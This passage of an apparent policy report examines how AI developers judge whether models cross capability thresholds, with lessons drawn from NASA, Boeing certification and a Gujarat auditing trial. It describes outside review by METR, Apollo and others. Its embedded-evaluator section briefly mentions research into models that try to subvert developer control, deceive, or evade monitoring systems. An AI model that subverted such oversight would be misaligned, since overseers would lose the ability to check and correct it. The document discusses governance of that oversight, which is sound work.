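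Anthropic's next survey shows how a one-sided follow-up can influence later judgments. Of the eighteen staff surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of improvements. Anthropic did not follow up with any of them, but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, "as they did in the last model release". In that release, Anthropic had followed up only with people who gave high answers, so the numbers had little room to rise.

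Even if the other thirteen put the chance at zero, and the one "yes" meant only slightly more than 50%, the mean would be about 14%. A survey that seems reassuring can therefore look alarming when one averages the probabilities. The average did not settle the verdict here, because Anthropic had by then replaced the entry-level threshold.

The developer also needs to set action levels before anyone answers. Staff cannot reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.3% chance, so even a very low mean should not clear a model without other evidence. A mean above 5% might trigger a trial in which the model spends several weeks on real junior research projects. Above 20%, the developer might treat the model as over the threshold unless the trial showed otherwise. These figures are only illustrations, but setting any figures in advance would be better than deciding afterwards what "many" means.

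METR also wanted a larger sample and more detail on what access respondents had and for how long. Tripling the sample to 48 would lower the share of researchers who could still disagree after a unanimous "no" from about 17% to about 6%. But more respondents would not correct a mistake that they all share.

The developer could detect such a mistake by adding survey questions whose answers can be checked. Each respondent could estimate the chance that the model will finish each of five specific projects within a week, and the developer could then run the projects. If the model finishes half of the projects that staff gave a 10% chance, their answers to the main question are probably too low as well. METR also suggested tracking measures other than surveys, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which might show a change earlier.

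### Where procedures fall short

Assessors in a small company know roughly when a model will launch. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the model's own tests and analyse the results, and it considered this a risk to the integrity of future evaluations. Staff working under time pressure cannot be blind to the schedule, and those who know a model best have usually worked with its predecessor too. Outside graders and analysts are easier to blind, but they see only part of the evidence.

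None of these procedures removes the incentive to launch. A company that wants a reassuring verdict can write a lenient rule, choose an easy fallback test or set its action level just above the figure it expects. Writing the rule long before the model exists makes this harder, because nobody yet knows which limits the model will exceed.

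## Safeguards in who makes and checks the judgment

How well a developer's rules for judging a model work depends on the people who apply them. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, helps make the determination and is also responsible for the company's revenue. A reviewer who gains nothing from an early launch has less reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using outside assessors, who it thinks provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

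A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints and pays them, what they can see, whether they may publish and whether they can stop a release. A reviewer may be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, one who sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish can warn the company but not the public. Freedom to publish is also of little use to a reviewer who has read only the system card, because they will have little to add to it.

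### NASA's safety office

After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office in 1986, but its headquarters staff mostly wrote policy and gave advice. The safety staff who dealt with the shuttle worked at NASA's field centres, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they depended for funding on the shuttle programme they were overseeing. The programme's manager was also responsible for cost and schedule.

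The Board recommended moving several decisions from the programme to an independent technical authority. The authority would set technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this system, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint on the boosters, and shuttle managers could not have declined to call the foam loss on STS-112 an anomaly.

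NASA created the authority under its chief engineer around the start of 2005. By 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had spread it across the field centres' engineering organisations. The engineers who held it still did not answer to programme managers, but they were closer to the programmes than the Board had wanted.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might still come off some parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Both men put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter there.

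Discovery's safe return is weak evidence of who was right. But before Columbia's last flight, no senior safety official had objected to flying with the foam problem. In 2006 two did so on the record, and the head of the agency had to explain himself, though the two officials couldn't stop the launch.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing has run its own unit for this since 2009, and while it was developing the 737 MAX, it chose and managed the employees who represented the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

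The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had loyalties to both organizations. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A US House committee found that some of these representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

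The FAA did not reliably correct for this. Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification, and argue that trust built over decades of successful cooperation had replaced checking.

There is a good argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and flying had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on delegation. After the two crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress kept the practice but passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

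An AI developer's internal risk team resembles Boeing's certification unit, except that no US agency has to approve the risk team's members or conclusions. Adding reviewers to such a team would make its work more thorough but would not make the team independent.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest experimental evidence on reviewers' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Since each factory chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

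In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year trial that they had run with the regulator at 473 factories. About half of these kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
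- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Rechecks showed that auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

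The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Truthful reports evidently gave factories a reason to reduce their emissions instead of relying on a friendly auditor.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It also dealt mainly with auditors who knowingly reported false numbers, and rechecks and bonuses may have less effect on someone who sincerely misreads the evidence. Random assignment and central payment should still help with sincere bias, because experiments on auditors suggest that a tie to an interested party can distort even private judgments.

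### Which features could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the fund could pay reviewers the same fee whatever they found. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thinks money is the main problem because nobody has settled who will pay for evaluators' work.

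Random assignment of reviewers is harder because few organisations can assess the most capable models. But a random draw among three qualified reviewers would still stop a developer from replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one. The body running the draw would have to exclude reviewers who have a conflict of interest or lack expertise in the relevant threat.

Rechecks suit AI tests well, since a second team can regrade transcripts or rerun a task on the same model. If the team rechecks a random fifth of the results, and five of all the results are wrong in a way it would notice, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In pollution control, the limit is a number, so repeating a measurement shows fairly directly whether a factory exceeded it. An AI developer, however, can report every score accurately and still be wrong about what the scores imply. A useful recheck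 would therefore also have to repeat the judgment about what the scores imply, ideally with a blinded second group.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the best-documented outside check on a capability verdict, and its terms were mixed. Besides the survey questions, METR saw an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. A small METR team could also discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

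Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information. Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review. It used neither power, even though METR criticised the report.

An unused veto can still influence a reviewer, who may soften a draft to get it approved. METR's published criticism was not soft, and Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR still wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

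The timing was a bigger weakness. METR began its review on 6 March, a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and published it on 8 May. That was too late to affect the launch, though the review could still improve the next survey and help the public judge how far to trust the verdict.

Anthropic kept its veto over some later work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic again could veto or redact the review and did neither.

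For its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted evidence. But Anthropic redacted so much that readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model arrive too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before release. It also argues that much of the risk depends on procedures that a test of the model does not cover.

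Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-level access by 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

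These terms are much better than those METR had in the spring, but not every reviewer gets them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Some caution is justified because details about weapons could help an attacker, but a company can redact such details without having the power to block the conclusion.

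Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits this principle poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

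In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore hurt METR less than losing a client would hurt a consultancy, though METR still needs the developer's permission for access.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

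- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to assess the systems that monitor its models.
- Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
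- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Critics said this was much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

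The terms for interviews are also restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks the four evaluators are good choices and that OpenAI deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

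### Which arrangements reach the verdict

A reviewer can assess how well a company monitors its models without checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they do not cover verdicts such as whether a model is High in biology. METR's reviews for Anthropic do cover the verdict on AI research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and less specific. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore apparently claim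 progress on those commitments without letting anyone check a capability verdict.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, as METR notes. They must also describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how much outsiders were involved. The law does not require them to accept an outsider's judgment on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

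The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model. The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must report its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

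The Code also contains an exception that could reintroduce anchoring. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company makes this comparison itself, so small differences could add up across successive models, as they did across the series of devices that led to the metal hip implant.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Reaches the capability verdict? | Latest status, late 2026 |
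|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The argument that risk from automated research is low | Yes, but after release | Published in May and November |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It can | Started by mid-October |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Yes, but Anthropic must approve publication | Under way in October |
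| OpenAI's four assessors | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards | No | Announced in November |
| White House accord | Safety practices | Not specifically | Signed in September; voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests for serious risks | Partly; the company still decides | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer chooses | No; it requires disclosure | In force since January |

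An audit law could also leave the determination itself unchecked, depending on what the auditor has to certify. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own policy could approve a badly reasoned determination, provided that the right people had signed it. To catch bad reasoning, the auditor would have to say whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Protected dissent and written replies

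Outsiders often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees will do so only if they think it is safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this account.

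A company needs rules about confidential information, and the public cannot tell which version is right. But the dispute itself may discourage people from talking to evaluators. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by writing down in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and letting evaluators interview any relevant employee in private. In October, METR asked developers for private interviews.

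SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include private evaluators, so an employee who reports a doubtful verdict to one may have less protection than an employee who reports it to the government.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up through people who are not under pressure to launch. A written reply has to address the argument, and anyone can later compare it with what happened. Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice before Challenger's launch and gave NASA a new recommendation, but they never had to answer Roger Boisjoly's physical argument about cold seals.

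If every assessor has to write down a probability that the model is over the threshold, they can record disagreement on an ordinary form without going over a manager's head. A right to object would not have been enough for Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wrote an email about getting photographs of the space shuttle Columbia but never sent it.

### The case against outside review

Outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it. Barkett and colleagues, who favour independent review, accept that expertise in the most advanced models accumulates inside the companies that develop them. Giving outsiders more access can reduce this gap. METR's study inside Anthropic gave a more alarming picture of the pace of research than the company's public statements had. Weaknesses in the tests affect a company's own testers as well as outsiders. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research,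 a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings.

Reviews also take time. METR's first review of the AI research verdict took about nine weeks from start to publication, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Reviewing every model would therefore mean long delays or superficial work. An embedded team can begin before a model is finished, and a developer could reserve full review for calls that are close to a threshold. Somebody other than the developer would then have to decide which calls are close, because otherwise the developer could avoid a review by sounding confident.

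Access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Developers therefore have a reason to keep evaluators on company hardware and limit what they can take away, though this makes evaluators more dependent on those developers.

Over a long relationship, outside reviewers can also come to share the developer's biases, because they talk mainly to its staff, start from its documents and need it to invite them back. They can also become anchored on their own earlier reviews. Suppose the developer's team and an outside team each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If the outside team relies on the same tests and interviews as the developer's team, both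 could miss it close to 30% of the time.

OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address the risk that an evaluator hopes for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators would help with anchoring and familiarity, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems. A developer could instead keep one experienced team and periodically bring in a second, blinded one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-equipped evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions. At a minimum, the developer could be required to respond publicly to an adverse finding before releasing the model.
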